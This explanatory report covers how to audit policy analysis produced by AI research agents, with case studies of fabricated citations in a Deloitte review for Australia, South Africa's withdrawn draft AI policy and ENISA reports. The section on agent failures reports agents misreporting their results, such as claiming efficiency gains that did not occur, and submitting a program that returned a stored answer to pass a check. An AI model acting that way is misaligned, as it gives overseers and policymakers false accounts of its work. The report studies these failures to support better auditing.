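# Auditing policy analysis produced largely by AI research agents

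## What AI research agents do and what an audit of their work checks

An AI research agent is a language model that plans and carries out several research steps by itself, such as searching, running code and drafting. Unlike a chatbot, which replies to one message at a time, an agent works on an instruction for minutes or hours and returns a finished analysis, which might be a literature review, a programme evaluation or the scores behind a country index. Governments act on such documents, so someone has to be able to check them. An audit of this work traces each claim to its source, looks for invented or badly weighed evidence, and establishes who is accountable for the result.

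In Brookings' *The train has left the station*, political scientists describe giving Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, a short file of instructions for a study of how companies responded to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Given such a file, the agent proposes a plan, which the user can approve or change, then collects data, writes and runs the analysis code, and drafts the text. The twenty-page study, with charts, statistics and replication files, took under an hour to produce, less time than most people would need to check it.

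The share of researchers who work this way is uncertain. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had tried AI chatbots or similar tools in their research, but only 20% used a command-line coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, more than once a week. Among economists, 39% did. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, recruited respondents for a study that offered them Claude accounts, so the sample probably overrepresents enthusiasts, as the company itself expects. On the other hand, the figures for coding agents exclude people who use them only through desktop apps.

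A smaller survey by APPAM, the US professional association for public policy research, found similar results. In APPAM's *2026 AI Survey* (2026), 84% of 322 respondents had used general-purpose AI assistants for research or policy analysis in the past year, and APPAM's *AI Survey Questions and Results* reports that 29% had used AI coding tools and agents. UK think tanks seem more cautious. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* (2026) describes analysts who use AI for menial tasks and publication but still form the policy ideas themselves.

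### One policy question, step by step

Suppose an education ministry asks whether the state should pay for free breakfasts in primary schools to reduce absence. (The question and all the breakfast trials below are invented.) *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that most research agents share, in which a model breaks the objective into sub-tasks, runs searches and code, writes up the results, and reviews the draft. For a policy question, it helps to divide the pipeline into smaller steps.

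The agent first has to frame the question by turning "cut absence" into something it can measure. Agents typically err here by answering a related question instead, for instance by using test scores because the data are easier to get. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight agent systems on 100 tasks from published science. They had an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares analyses, read the logs, code and reports of all 800 runs. In 68.1% of runs the agent chose a measure that did not reflect the research objective. Their percentages are rough because the tasks are scientific and they compared the judge with human experts on only 50 runs.

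The agent then searches, and it may stop too early or rely on the snippets in a results list without opening the pages. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that an agent running GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 tasks on one benchmark and 20 on another. GPT-5-mini is a small model, well behind the current ones, and the gap between the benchmarks suggests that the rate depends heavily on the task.

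Selecting sources is a separate step from searching, because an agent can find the right page and never open it. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a run in which the correct answer was the Taj-ul-Masajid mosque. The search results included three of the four pages with the evidence, but the agent instead opened a list of the largest mosques and answered "Faisal Mosque". In the breakfast case, the equivalent error would be to find three trials in the search results and open only the one with the striking result.

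The agent extracts facts from the pages it has opened, and can reverse the direction of an effect or apply a finding about one group to everybody. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compares conclusions from models and agents with published systematic reviews. Depending on the system, between 44.8% and 84.0% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review.

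If the ministry has attendance records, the agent also analyzes them statistically. Its code may not do what the methods section describes, a mismatch that Fei and colleagues report in 72.1% of runs. The agent may also damage the data. One of the political scientists at Brookings asked an agent to clean up some files and found that it had deleted half the data, which he later recovered.

Next, the agent weighs the results against each other. It can go wrong here by relying on an early or prominent source and disregarding those that conflict with it. Yu and colleagues found this error in 10 of 100 reports from one research agent and 23 of 100 from another.

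Agents also introduce errors while drafting. When they lack evidence, they may invent content to fill the gap, as the same two agents did in 25 and 80 reports. A subtler error is to leave out uncertainty when stating a finding. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test on clinical evidence, the typical error was to describe the evidence as low-certainty and then state the effect without qualification.

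Agents often notice some of these problems when they review their own drafts, but don't act on them. In 82.5% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent wrote down a serious flaw and delivered the conclusion unrevised. One agent reported that its simple forecasting model beat a more complex one by 22.4%. It left that figure in the abstract even though it had noted in its review that the complex model was almost certainly broken and called the finding "uninterpretable".

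### Three kinds of faulty evidence

These errors leave three kinds of faulty evidence in the finished report. Fabricated evidence is an invented source, quotation, number or result. Misattributed evidence is a real source cited for something that isn't in it. Misweighted evidence is real evidence with more or less influence on the conclusion than its quality and relevance justify.

In a hypothetical example, three trials have tested free school breakfasts. The Northfield trial, in 12 schools, found two extra days of attendance per pupil per year. The Eastmoor and Lowland trials, in 150 schools each, found no measurable change. An honest report would mention all three. The sentence "The ___ trial shows that free breakfasts add two days of attendance a year" matches the named trial's result only if the name is Northfield.

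| Trial in the sentence | Fault | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Harwick | Fabricated: there is no Harwick trial | Look the trial up |
| Eastmoor | Misattributed: Eastmoor found no change | Open the paper and compare it with the sentence |
| Northfield | Misweighted: two larger trials disagree | Search for the other evidence and compare size and quality |

The Northfield version is hard to catch because the trial exists and the paper does report the two days. A reviewer who checks both will find nothing wrong unless they also know about Eastmoor and Lowland.

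An agent can also fabricate its own results, for example by reporting a figure from a regression it never ran. Searching a library catalogue won't reveal this, so the reviewer needs the data, code, outputs and run logs behind the written analysis.

As models improve, fabrication seems to decline faster than other faults. Across the eight systems that Fei and colleagues tested, the number of runs with invented results ranged from 3 to 36, and invented evidence of all kinds was much rarer in the strongest systems. But claims without support in the run's own files appeared at nearly the same rate in all eight. An audit that checks only for fake references will therefore find fewer and fewer problems, even though the reports may not have become much more reliable.

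### Four questions an audit can ask

- Does the source exist? A lookup answers this, and software can do most of the work.
- Does the source support the claim? Somebody has to open it and read the relevant passage.
- Does the analysis run again with the same result? This is reproducibility, and it takes the original data and code.
- Would other reasonable choices change the conclusion? The auditor has to redo the work with other sources, or with another specification, meaning a complete set of analytic choices such as sample, variables and statistical model.

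Work that passes one check in an audit may still fail the next. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that had to search for the best configuration of an error-correcting code for quantum computers. The program it submitted returned a stored answer, and the actual search was turned off by default. Anyone who reran the program would get the same result every time but would not learn whether the search supported it.

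The question about other reasonable choices applies to reading as much as to statistics. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, give it a precise form. Take a fixed pool of N documents and score each from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it). If Y_i is the score of document i, the pool as a whole supports

θ* = (Y_1 + … + Y_N) / N

An agent reads only some of the pool, so its evidence has a different average. If Northfield scores 0.6 and the two larger trials score 0, the pool average is 0.2, but an agent that stops after Northfield has 0.6. (Equal weights are a convention here; an auditor could give the larger trials more.)

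For 200 questions from medical reviews, Xiao and colleagues gave agents the same pool of studies and changed only the order of the search results, putting either supporting or opposing studies first. The average over the studies that the agents read shifted by 0.24. A report's conclusion could therefore depend on the order of the search results even if every citation in it were correct.

They also propose a correction. It predicts a score for every document in the pool, then adjusts the average of those predictions using the documents the agent did read:

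estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × Σ (actual score − predicted score) / (N × p × s)

K is the maximum number of search rounds, p is the probability that the agent would pick that document, and s is the probability that it would search long enough to reach that round. Unlikely picks get more weight because they represent documents the agent tended to pass over. After a further step to stabilize the estimates from short searches, the correction cut the effect of ordering from 0.24 to 0.15, but the error against the pool average fell only from 0.174 to 0.158. A larger obstacle is that the auditor must know the whole pool and the agent's probabilities at each step, and a finished government report includes neither.

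### A log of actions and a record of evidence

A run log is the time-ordered record of an agent's searches, commands, outputs and revisions. Provenance is the record of a claim's source, the passage or data used, and each step applied to it. Rasheed and colleagues argue that even a complete run log does not contain the provenance.

The main example is The AI Scientist, an automated research system asked to reduce the computing resources needed to train a neural network. Accuracy rose, but so did the number of computing operations, by 23%, and the running time, by 18%. The system still wrote a paper claiming improved efficiency. The log contained the code and the numbers but no explanation of why the system had treated higher accuracy as efficiency, and the outside evaluators spent hours working out what had happened.

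Rasheed and colleagues would have the agent build a graph while it works. Each source enters with an excerpt and a time stamp, each inference with its type and the model that made it, and each claim with its place in the report. Labelled links connect them: one item supports another, contradicts it, refines it or is a prerequisite for it. A reviewer can start from a sentence and walk back to the passage. Four measures then describe how auditable the report is:

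- Provenance coverage: the share of claims with a complete path back to sources.
- Provenance soundness: the share of citations in which the source actually supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency: the share of conflicts between sources that the system detects and reports.
- Audit effort: the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

This proposal's one worked example illustrates it but does not test it. Rasheed and colleagues answer the objection that such graphs take too many resources by arguing that checking a report by hand afterwards can take more than producing it. That seems right for long reports. A harder problem is that the graph omits sources the agent never retrieved. If the agent retrieved Northfield and Eastmoor but reported only Northfield, contradiction transparency exposes the omission. If it never retrieved Eastmoor, the graph contains no conflict, and the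 misweighted sentence passes on every measure. A model also generates the links, so a reviewer still has to read some of the passages.

Logs are still useful because they can refute a claim even where they cannot justify one. In one run that Fei and colleagues examined, the report cited a Volkswagen web page as the "primary source" for the company's sustainability ratings. The log showed that the agent had never fetched that page and that its attempts to fetch other addresses on the site had failed.

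### What outsiders can see

All of this assumes that the auditor knows an agent did the work and has access to its files. In public incidents, outsiders can rarely tell how much of a document AI produced. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, discusses a 2025 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in which 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong by one count. George can describe the faulty references only as "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous". In the US government's Make Our Children Healthy Again report, dozens of footnotes carried a marker typical of citations from OpenAI's tools. The marker suggests that a model supplied the references, but it doesn't show who wrote the argument. PolitiFact asked the health department about the report and got no answer.

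Disclosure rules have not ensured that authors report how they use AI. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) reports 38 untraceable citations in the 2025 proceedings of four conferences. All four conferences required authors to acknowledge AI use, but no paper in the dataset acknowledged using it for citations. In policy research, institutions often have no disclosure rules. Of APPAM's respondents, 38% said that their institution had none, and 91% wanted clearer standards for disclosure.

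Detection software gives only a rough indication of AI use. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) ran a commercial detector, Pangram, on 3,068 documents from ten US and Chinese government-related sources. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI writing. Pangram's maker helped fund the study. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn that detectors are brittle and advise against confident claims about single documents. They also list distinguishing AI drafting from AI editing as an unsolved problem.

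The extent of AI use is clear in Project APE, an archive of policy evaluations that agents write and AI models judge. It is much less clear in Deloitte's review of Australia's welfare penalties, where errors were found only after publication. A reviewer of a document like Deloitte's has to start with the text and its references.

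## Deloitte's review of Australia's welfare penalties: errors found after publication

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalizes unemployed people who don't meet the conditions of their benefits, for example by suspending their payments. An IT system applies many of these penalties automatically. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the system followed the law and the department's own policies. Deloitte had to deliver a Statement of Assurance and a longer final report with options for improvement, according to a letter from the firm that the Department of Finance (2025) released.

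Deloitte's fee for the review was about A$440,000, according to Tadros and Karp's Australian Financial Review article, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (2025). Deloitte found that the welfare penalty system had poor documentation, undetected defects and a punitive design that made the effects of errors worse. It also could not assure the government that the framework complied with the law. Many people depended on the findings, because the system issued nearly 350,000 payment suspensions in the first quarter of 2025, according to the Greens' press release, *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

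Deloitte's staff used generative AI for parts of this work. Nothing in the released letters suggests that an AI research agent produced the analysis, and the full extent of AI use is still unknown.

### How an outsider found the errors

Officials checked the footnotes before publication, but only for formatting. On 1 July 2025 one of them sent Deloitte a list of twelve problems, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) has since released with other correspondence. Nine were about broken links and three were about page numbers. This kind of check can't expose an invented book if the footnote has no link.

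Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed multiple errors in the published report, which is dated 4 July. On 22 August, a journalist at the Australian Financial Review raised an academic's concerns with the department, along with the results of some simple checks that did not require access to Deloitte's files. Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at Rudge's university, had confirmed that two books cited under her name did not exist. The invented titles looked plausible because she had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on the rule of law. The journalist could not find an article attributed to Carolyn Adams, and an article by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney had appeared in the journal under a different title from the one cited.

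A second enquiry five days later concerned Amato v Commonwealth, a leading case against "robodebt", an earlier automated scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts. Deloitte's report quoted the judge as ruling that entitlements "cannot lawfully be reduced based on an assumption unsupported by evidence". The court's orders contain no such sentence. Deloitte had already assured the department that the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, but this quotation was in the body of the report.

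| Kind of error | Example | What the check found |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent work | A 2021 book by Crawford on the welfare agency Centrelink, cited in six footnotes | Crawford confirmed that it does not exist |
| Invented quotation | A ruling by "Justice Davis" in paragraphs 25 and 26 of the Amato orders | The judge's name is Davies, and the orders have no such paragraphs |
| Wrong case number | A 2021 citation for Amato | The number belongs to an unrelated migration case |
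| Wrong details of a real work | A Senate report credited to the community affairs committee | The education and employment committee wrote it |
| Doubtful support | Carney's article, cited for a recommendation on software design | The article argues against excessive conditions on welfare |

The department then checked the footnotes of both documents and marked each entry "Accurate" or "Review required". It flagged more than 40 entries in the final report, many for small errors such as a misspelt name or a wrong year. The checkers were inconsistent, flagging the wrong number on a 2017 Ombudsman report in three footnotes but passing the same mistake in two others. They also marked interview records as accurate while noting they were on file and not public. Their table has a column for a link to each source but none for the sentence it is supposed to support, so they mainly tested whether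 the references existed.

### What Deloitte used AI for

On 2 September Deloitte gave its account to the Department of Finance, which oversees government purchasing. The employment department had agreed to let Deloitte analyze the framework's computer code with tools that were built on ChatGPT and ran on the department's own cloud account. At the end of the project, Deloitte's staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's in-house AI platform, to prepare the documents for publication. They used them to shorten a summary of the Amato case, and to complete the citations and format them to match a style guide.

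A language model asked to "complete" a citation can fill the gaps with plausible details, which may be why some citations paired real authors with false titles. Deloitte acknowledged that the AI tools had produced the inaccurate citations and wrote that its staff had reviewed the output but had not caught every error.

This account may be incomplete. Web addresses in two of the original report's footnotes contained stray site names, numbers and plus signs, which resemble the source labels in ChatGPT's search answers. If the stray text came from ChatGPT, the chatbot helped find some of the sources as well as format them. The department's checkers passed one of the two footnotes as accurate.

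Deloitte and the department also disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. Deloitte told Finance that it had informed the department of the "nature and cause" of the errors. Tania Rishniw, the department's deputy secretary, replied on 8 September that Deloitte had apologized for the errors but had never attributed them to AI. Her letter is in a second set of documents from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Deloitte later conceded that it had not initially told the department about using AI, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), another Australian Financial Review article.

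The corrected report, which the department published on 3 October, has a new passage in its methodology disclosing the use of a tool chain based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for what Deloitte called "traceability and documentation gaps". This is the code analysis that the department had approved. Deloitte's letter about the corrections listed no other addition about AI, so a reader of the new methodology would not learn about the use of AI that had produced the false citations.

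Rudge called the passage a "confession" and concluded that AI had done the core analysis. The letters show only that AI supported the code analysis and, separately, introduced errors into the references. But they don't show how much of that analysis the tools did or how staff verified it, so Rudge's suspicion was reasonable.

### Replacing references after the conclusion is written

Deloitte sent the department replacements for eleven footnotes on the evening of 22 August, the same day the department passed on the journalist's questions. In all six footnotes that cited the nonexistent Centrelink book, Deloitte substituted the same real chapter, by Crawford and two colleagues. The false citations had given page numbers between 45 and 125, but the replacements gave none, so a reader would not know which passage of the chapter to compare with Deloitte's claim.

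The replacement for the Adams article is harder to defend. The false title was about choice and responsibility in social security. Deloitte replaced the reference with two real articles, neither of which mentions social security in its title. The first, by Adams, is about the structure of the Australian information commissioner's office. Deloitte introduced it with "cf", a legal signal that usually means "compare". The second, by two other scholars, is about regulation.

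The corrected report replaced some of the false references with several new ones each. Rudge objected to this and took it as a sign that the original claims had not been based on any particular source. If a sentence was based on one paper and a tool garbled the title, the correction should cite that one paper.

Suppose that the report on school breakfasts had cited the invented Harwick trial to support its claim of two extra days of attendance. After the false citation is discovered, the authors search for a real trial with the same result and find Northfield. The report still omits two larger trials with conflicting results, so the correction has only replaced fabricated evidence with misweighted evidence. To avoid this, the authors would have to show that they had Northfield before they wrote the sentence, or else search again for evidence on both sides and be prepared to change the sentence.

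Deloitte may have a defence, because its staff gave the AI tools what it called the "complete source list" along with the draft citations, and the real works could have been on that list from the start. A dated copy of the list would do much to settle the question. Deloitte sent the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations marked-up copies of both documents, but under the subject line "Not for distribution". The department's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), carried a short public notice that mentioned "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", but did not specify them on the page.

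### Whether the findings stood

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. The department agreed that "the substance of the independent review is retained". Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed and initially undisclosed method.

Much of the review did not depend on academic literature. The methods listed in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Statement of Assurance* include a technical evaluation of the IT system, an analysis of internal documents and interviews with staff. A false reference to a law book doesn't refute the review's criticism of the system's documentation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, had separately found that some of the framework's penalties were unlawful. The Greens demanded a full refund but kept citing Deloitte's findings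 against the framework.

The recommendations are more open to question, because some of them did rely on the literature. Deloitte cited Carney in support of a new strategy for developing the system, built around modular software. The journalist pointed out that Carney's article argues against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning too many rigid conditions on benefits. Deloitte called the conflict "largely academic in nature" and "misguided". It replied that Carney objects to inflexible treatment and that modular software would allow more human review of individual cases. Even if Deloitte is right, this shows only that Carney's argument is compatible with the recommendation, not that it supports it.

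Rudge's verdict therefore seems too sweeping for the findings about the IT system, while Deloitte's assurance gives outsiders little evidence to assess. A reviewer could settle the matter by setting aside the literature and checking whether each recommendation still follows from the code, documents and interviews, but much of that material is not public. The answer still matters in practice because the department planned to bring the framework back in phases from 26 October 2026, according to People Matters' *Australia to restart targeted compliance framework from October 2026*.

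### Who answered for the report

Deloitte's contract made it responsible for the quality of what it delivered. On 27 August Rishniw asked her contact at the firm, whose name is blacked out in the released email, for a "personal assurance" that it would verify the corrected report. The partner in charge of the review was leaving the firm by December. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* notes that neither the firm nor the government had named the partner. The department's secretary, Natalie James, believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to check AI output but did not know how many.

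Deloitte Australia's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, was the first person to take public responsibility by name. In a letter to James dated 14 October, she admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" but did not mention AI (Deloitte, 2025). By then the report had been in dispute for almost eight weeks.

The department was both the client and the publisher. It had approved one use of AI, checked the links and put the report on its website. When the errors emerged, though, it treated them as Deloitte's problem. An official declined to approve the firm's proposed media statement because it rested on Deloitte's own assurances, and the department referred the journalist's second enquiry to Deloitte. The minister's spokesman, in turn, referred questions to the department. Yet the department also told the public that the recommendations were unchanged. That made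 it partly answerable for them, although the only check it is known to have made itself was of the footnotes. (UK government and Cochrane rules try to prevent this kind of confusion by naming the responsible people in advance.)

### Refunds and contract terms

In a letter of 8 September, Rishniw demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax, or about 22% of the fee, and Deloitte repaid it. The payment schedule determined the amount, with the last instalment due on delivery of a final report that met professional standards. The amount wasn't an estimate of how much of the work was faulty or what the errors had cost the department. A refund also leaves the document in circulation, so it doesn't help readers decide what to believe.

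The government had stronger remedies available. Officials said in December that they could seek more money if the Department of Finance found a breach of the Commonwealth Supplier Code of Conduct, which sets minimum standards for contractors. The department was still investigating, and was also reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Parliament receives regular reports on code breaches by consultants, but a breach in a A$440,000 contract would not appear in them. The reports cover only contracts worth A$2 million or more, according to the department's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026), a briefing for Senate hearings.

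Contract terms on AI were weak when Deloitte delivered the report. Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) point out in *New model clauses for AI and what they mean for procurement* that the government had issued model clauses, but agencies did not have to use them. The Department of Finance has since rewritten the templates for its management advisory panel, through which Deloitte was hired. The new templates, which the department released in response to an information request, let an agency either forbid AI or consent to it. If the agency consents, the supplier must describe the planned use, keep to approved systems, check their output and retain detailed records.

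These terms would have covered Deloitte's use of ChatGPT and MyAssist on the citations. The firm would have needed approval to use these tools, and its records might now show whether the replacement sources were on the original list. But the supplier keeps the records under the templates, so an outside reader would still depend on the agency to obtain and publish them.

Progress on a broader clause has been slow. In another Senate briefing, *APS AI Plan* (2026), the Department of Finance promised in January 2026 that standard wording would be ready by the end of March to make consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used AI. In May the department was still updating the standard contracts.

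Similar errors have turned up in other Deloitte reports. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, November 2025) describes a Deloitte study of the shortage of nurses and doctors in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The study cited several fake papers under the names of real researchers, much as the Australian report had done with Crawford. A reviewer who looked up only the researchers would have found nothing wrong. It is unclear how much AI was involved in the Canadian report. Australia's new contract terms would not bind Deloitte's Canadian firm, because its national firms are legally separate.

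In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* that Western Australia's government was seeking a refund for a A$166,000 Deloitte study on merging three universities. This time Deloitte disclosed in the report that it had used AI to gather research, summarize information and proofread. The report still cited nonexistent sources, which critics first pointed out on Reddit. Guardian Australia then found arithmetic errors, including a total of A$399 million for two merger costs that add up to A$659 million. The state government said it had been told the errors do not change the modelling or the findings.

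## South Africa's withdrawn AI policy: checking whether references exist

With Cabinet's approval, South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026. The draft proposed several new institutions, including an AI safety institute, an ethics board and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI. The minister withdrew the draft sixteen days later because at least six of its 67 references were to articles that do not exist.

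Two officials later acknowledged that they or their colleagues had used ChatGPT to edit the document. The extent of any other AI use is unknown, and no public evidence suggests that an AI research agent wrote the policy.

### How outsiders found the false references

Tyronne McCrindle runs Article One, a group that promotes public participation in government. He recounts in *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight* that he had already asked the minister for more time to comment on the AI policy when somebody told him that its reference list included a fictitious journal. He checked the list and found six sources that seemed to be fabricated. The minister's office declined to extend the deadline, and he wrote back on 24 April to report the suspect sources.

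The news site News24 had been checking the same list and published its findings within a day. Its article *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) gives five examples. The reporters searched for each journal and article title. They found no sign that the "AI Policy Journal" existed. The other four journals are real, but editors at three of them could not find the articles or denied publishing them. The managing editor of the South African Journal of Philosophy also said that nobody with the first author's surname, Burman, had ever written for it. The fifth article was cited as appearing in volume 67, issue 1 of the Journal of African Law, but it isn't in that issue.

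The usual count of six nonexistent references is probably too low. MyBroadband's *I am sorry. It should not have happened. I am embarrassed* (2026) reproduces the six entries in Article One's letter, which do not include the one from the Journal of African Law, so the two lists together contain seven. TechAfrica News' *South Africa Hands AI Policy Over to Expert Panel After Draft Withdrawal* (2026) reports that a month later the minister, Solly Malatsi, still told Parliament there were "at least up to a maximum of six". Nobody seems to have published findings on all 67 references.

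### The withdrawal and the search for a cause

The department first called the errors "minor referencing discrepancies" and said they did not affect the substance of the policy. It was still trying to find out where the errors came from, so it could hardly have known which passages depended on them.

Malatsi took the opposite view in a statement on 26 April, quoted in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), saying that the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy". He thought the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without verifying them. MyBroadband's *South Africa officially withdraws draft AI policy with fake AI sources* (2026) reports that the formal notice of withdrawal, which was only two paragraphs long, did not come until 12 June.

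On 26 May a parliamentary committee asked how the references had got through drafting, internal review and Cabinet. Malatsi replied that "we did not individually go through the verification of each reference", ITWeb reported. The department also had no system for checking them. It had relied on staff to disclose their use of AI, and they had not done so.

According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, tried to explain the false references by pointing to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair pressed her, she would not confirm that the references had come from it. Six of the seven fictitious titles mention South Africa and the other mentions Africa, so a Chilean document is an unlikely source. A language model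 might have adapted Chilean references to South Africa during translation or editing, or it might have invented the false ones outright. Finding out which would require the successive drafts and the ChatGPT conversations.

The department suspended two officials, whom it has not named, and Jordan-Dyani told the committee that disciplinary hearings would begin within weeks. No outcome seems to be public. Committee members worried that the two were scapegoats, since so many other people had handled the draft. Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". He had already apologized on television and taken responsibility for the lack of oversight. He was still the minister in September, when he promised a new draft by March 2027, as Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*.

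The Department of Home Affairs had also just suspended two officials over AI-generated sources, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy* (2026).

A panel of seven unpaid experts is now reviewing the AI policy. Its tasks include recommending revisions or removals and replacing flawed citations, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). Removing a sentence that has no source is safer than finding a new source for it, which is as risky here as it was for Deloitte. According to Whitehead's *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026), the public will not see the result before March 2027. The episode has therefore delayed the policy by at least eleven months.

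### ENISA corrected its report instead

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a similar problem but kept its work online. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious of two ENISA reports from October and November 2025 because many passages sounded inconclusive. They clicked the footnote links and found that many did not work. In one of the reports, 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect, according to findings by the magazine Der Spiegel that are summarized in heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*.

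A dead link doesn't prove that anybody invented a source, because websites move their pages. The wording of the addresses was better evidence. One supposed Microsoft address included "APT29", a common name for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. A genuine page that had moved would more likely have used Microsoft's name for the group in its address.

ENISA admitted "human errors", took responsibility, and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". That could be true, since Deloitte's staff ended up with false citations after using AI for a formatting task. But the full extent of ENISA's AI use is also unknown.

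The October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* by Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025), has since been corrected. Its change log has two entries, from December 2025 and January 2026, and both consist only of the words "References edited". The log doesn't show which footnotes changed or whether any sentence lost its only source.

Both decisions seem defensible. ENISA's report draws on 4,875 recorded incidents, and withdrawing it would have removed a lot of information that nobody had challenged. The South African draft was a proposal open for public comment until 10 June, and leaving it in place would have meant asking people to spend weeks on a text its own department no longer trusted. The weak point of ENISA's response is the change log. According to the report's methodology, the footnotes "substantiate" the agency's analysis, so changing a footnote changes the evidence. A proper correction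 notice would list the old and new versions of each changed footnote.

### How to check a reference

Most of this checking is routine, and software can do much of it. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes one such program. Combining its method with the checks News24's reporters did by hand gives a four-step procedure.

1. **Resolve the identifier.** Many publications have a DOI, a permanent code that leads to the publisher's page. Look up the code and see which work it belongs to. If it leads nowhere, the authors may simply have mistyped it, so go on to the title search.
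2. **Match the details.** Compare the title, authors, journal and year on record with those in the reference. İlter's program scores the similarity of two titles letter by letter and accepts a match at 85%.
3. **Search by title.** If there is no identifier, or it leads to a different work, search for the title in large indexes such as Crossref and OpenAlex. Then look in the journal issue that the reference names.
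4. **Have a person decide.** Somebody reads every entry that the software could not confirm, searches more widely and, if necessary, writes to the journal's editor.

The program labels "not found" and "not checked" separately, because a database's failure to respond is no evidence that the work doesn't exist. The distinction matters even more for policy documents, which often cite reports, submissions and web pages that scholarly indexes leave out. Several entries in the South African list were submissions to the government's own inquiry.

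The second step catches a kind of error that a simple lookup would miss. İlter uses the term "chimeric reference" for a reference that combines parts of different real publications, or real and invented parts, into a publication that does not exist. One had the correct identifier for a 2023 paper on Self-Refine, a method by which language models improve their own answers, but it listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Resolving the identifier would seem to confirm this reference, so a checker has to compare the authors and title with those of the real paper to find the error.

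Comparing authors is not enough either. İlter found nine chimeric references, but an automated comparison of authors flagged only two. For five others, the title had changed so much that a search no longer led to the real paper, so the program had no authors to compare. Finding chimeric references still depended on somebody reading the entries.

### How many references to check

A reviewer with little time may want to check only a sample. Suppose a list has N references, of which K are false, and the reviewer picks n at random. The probability that the sample misses every false one is

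C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The top line counts the samples that contain only sound references, and the bottom line counts all possible samples. With 6 false references among 67 and a sample of ten, this is C(61, 10) / C(67, 10), or (61/67) × (60/66) × … × (52/58), which comes to about 36%.

| References checked at random | Chance of missing all 6 of 67 (South Africa) | Chance of missing all 26 of 492 (ENISA) |
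|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 58% |
| 20 | 11% | 33% |
| 30 | 2% | 19% |
| 50 | under 0.1% | 6% |

Finding no false references in a sample of ten would have been weak reassurance about the South African draft, and weaker still about ENISA's report. A sample of 30 would very probably have found at least one false reference in the South African draft, but only because the draft had several. If it had contained just one, a sample of 30 would have missed it 55% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to detect widespread fabrication but does not reliably rule out an isolated case.

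For a list of 67, it's hard to see why anyone would sample at all. At five minutes each, the whole list takes less than six hours, which is very little next to an eleven-month delay. With a longer list, a reviewer can improve the odds by starting with the most suspicious kind of entry. All seven of the known false references in the South African draft were supposed to be journal articles. (Somebody who had lazily checked the first ten entries would have been lucky, because numbers 5, 9 and 10 were false.)

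### How a rate of 17% became 0.14%

About 9% of the South African references were false and about 5% of ENISA's footnotes were incorrect. These figures don't show how common fabricated references are in general, since both documents became news because of their bad references.

İlter tried to measure the general rate of fabricated references in 50 recent survey papers about large language models. The first version, published in January 2026, put it at 17.0%. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with the paper's own breakdown of the errors, İlter rechecked the data and replaced the study in November. The second version found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, a rate of 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%).

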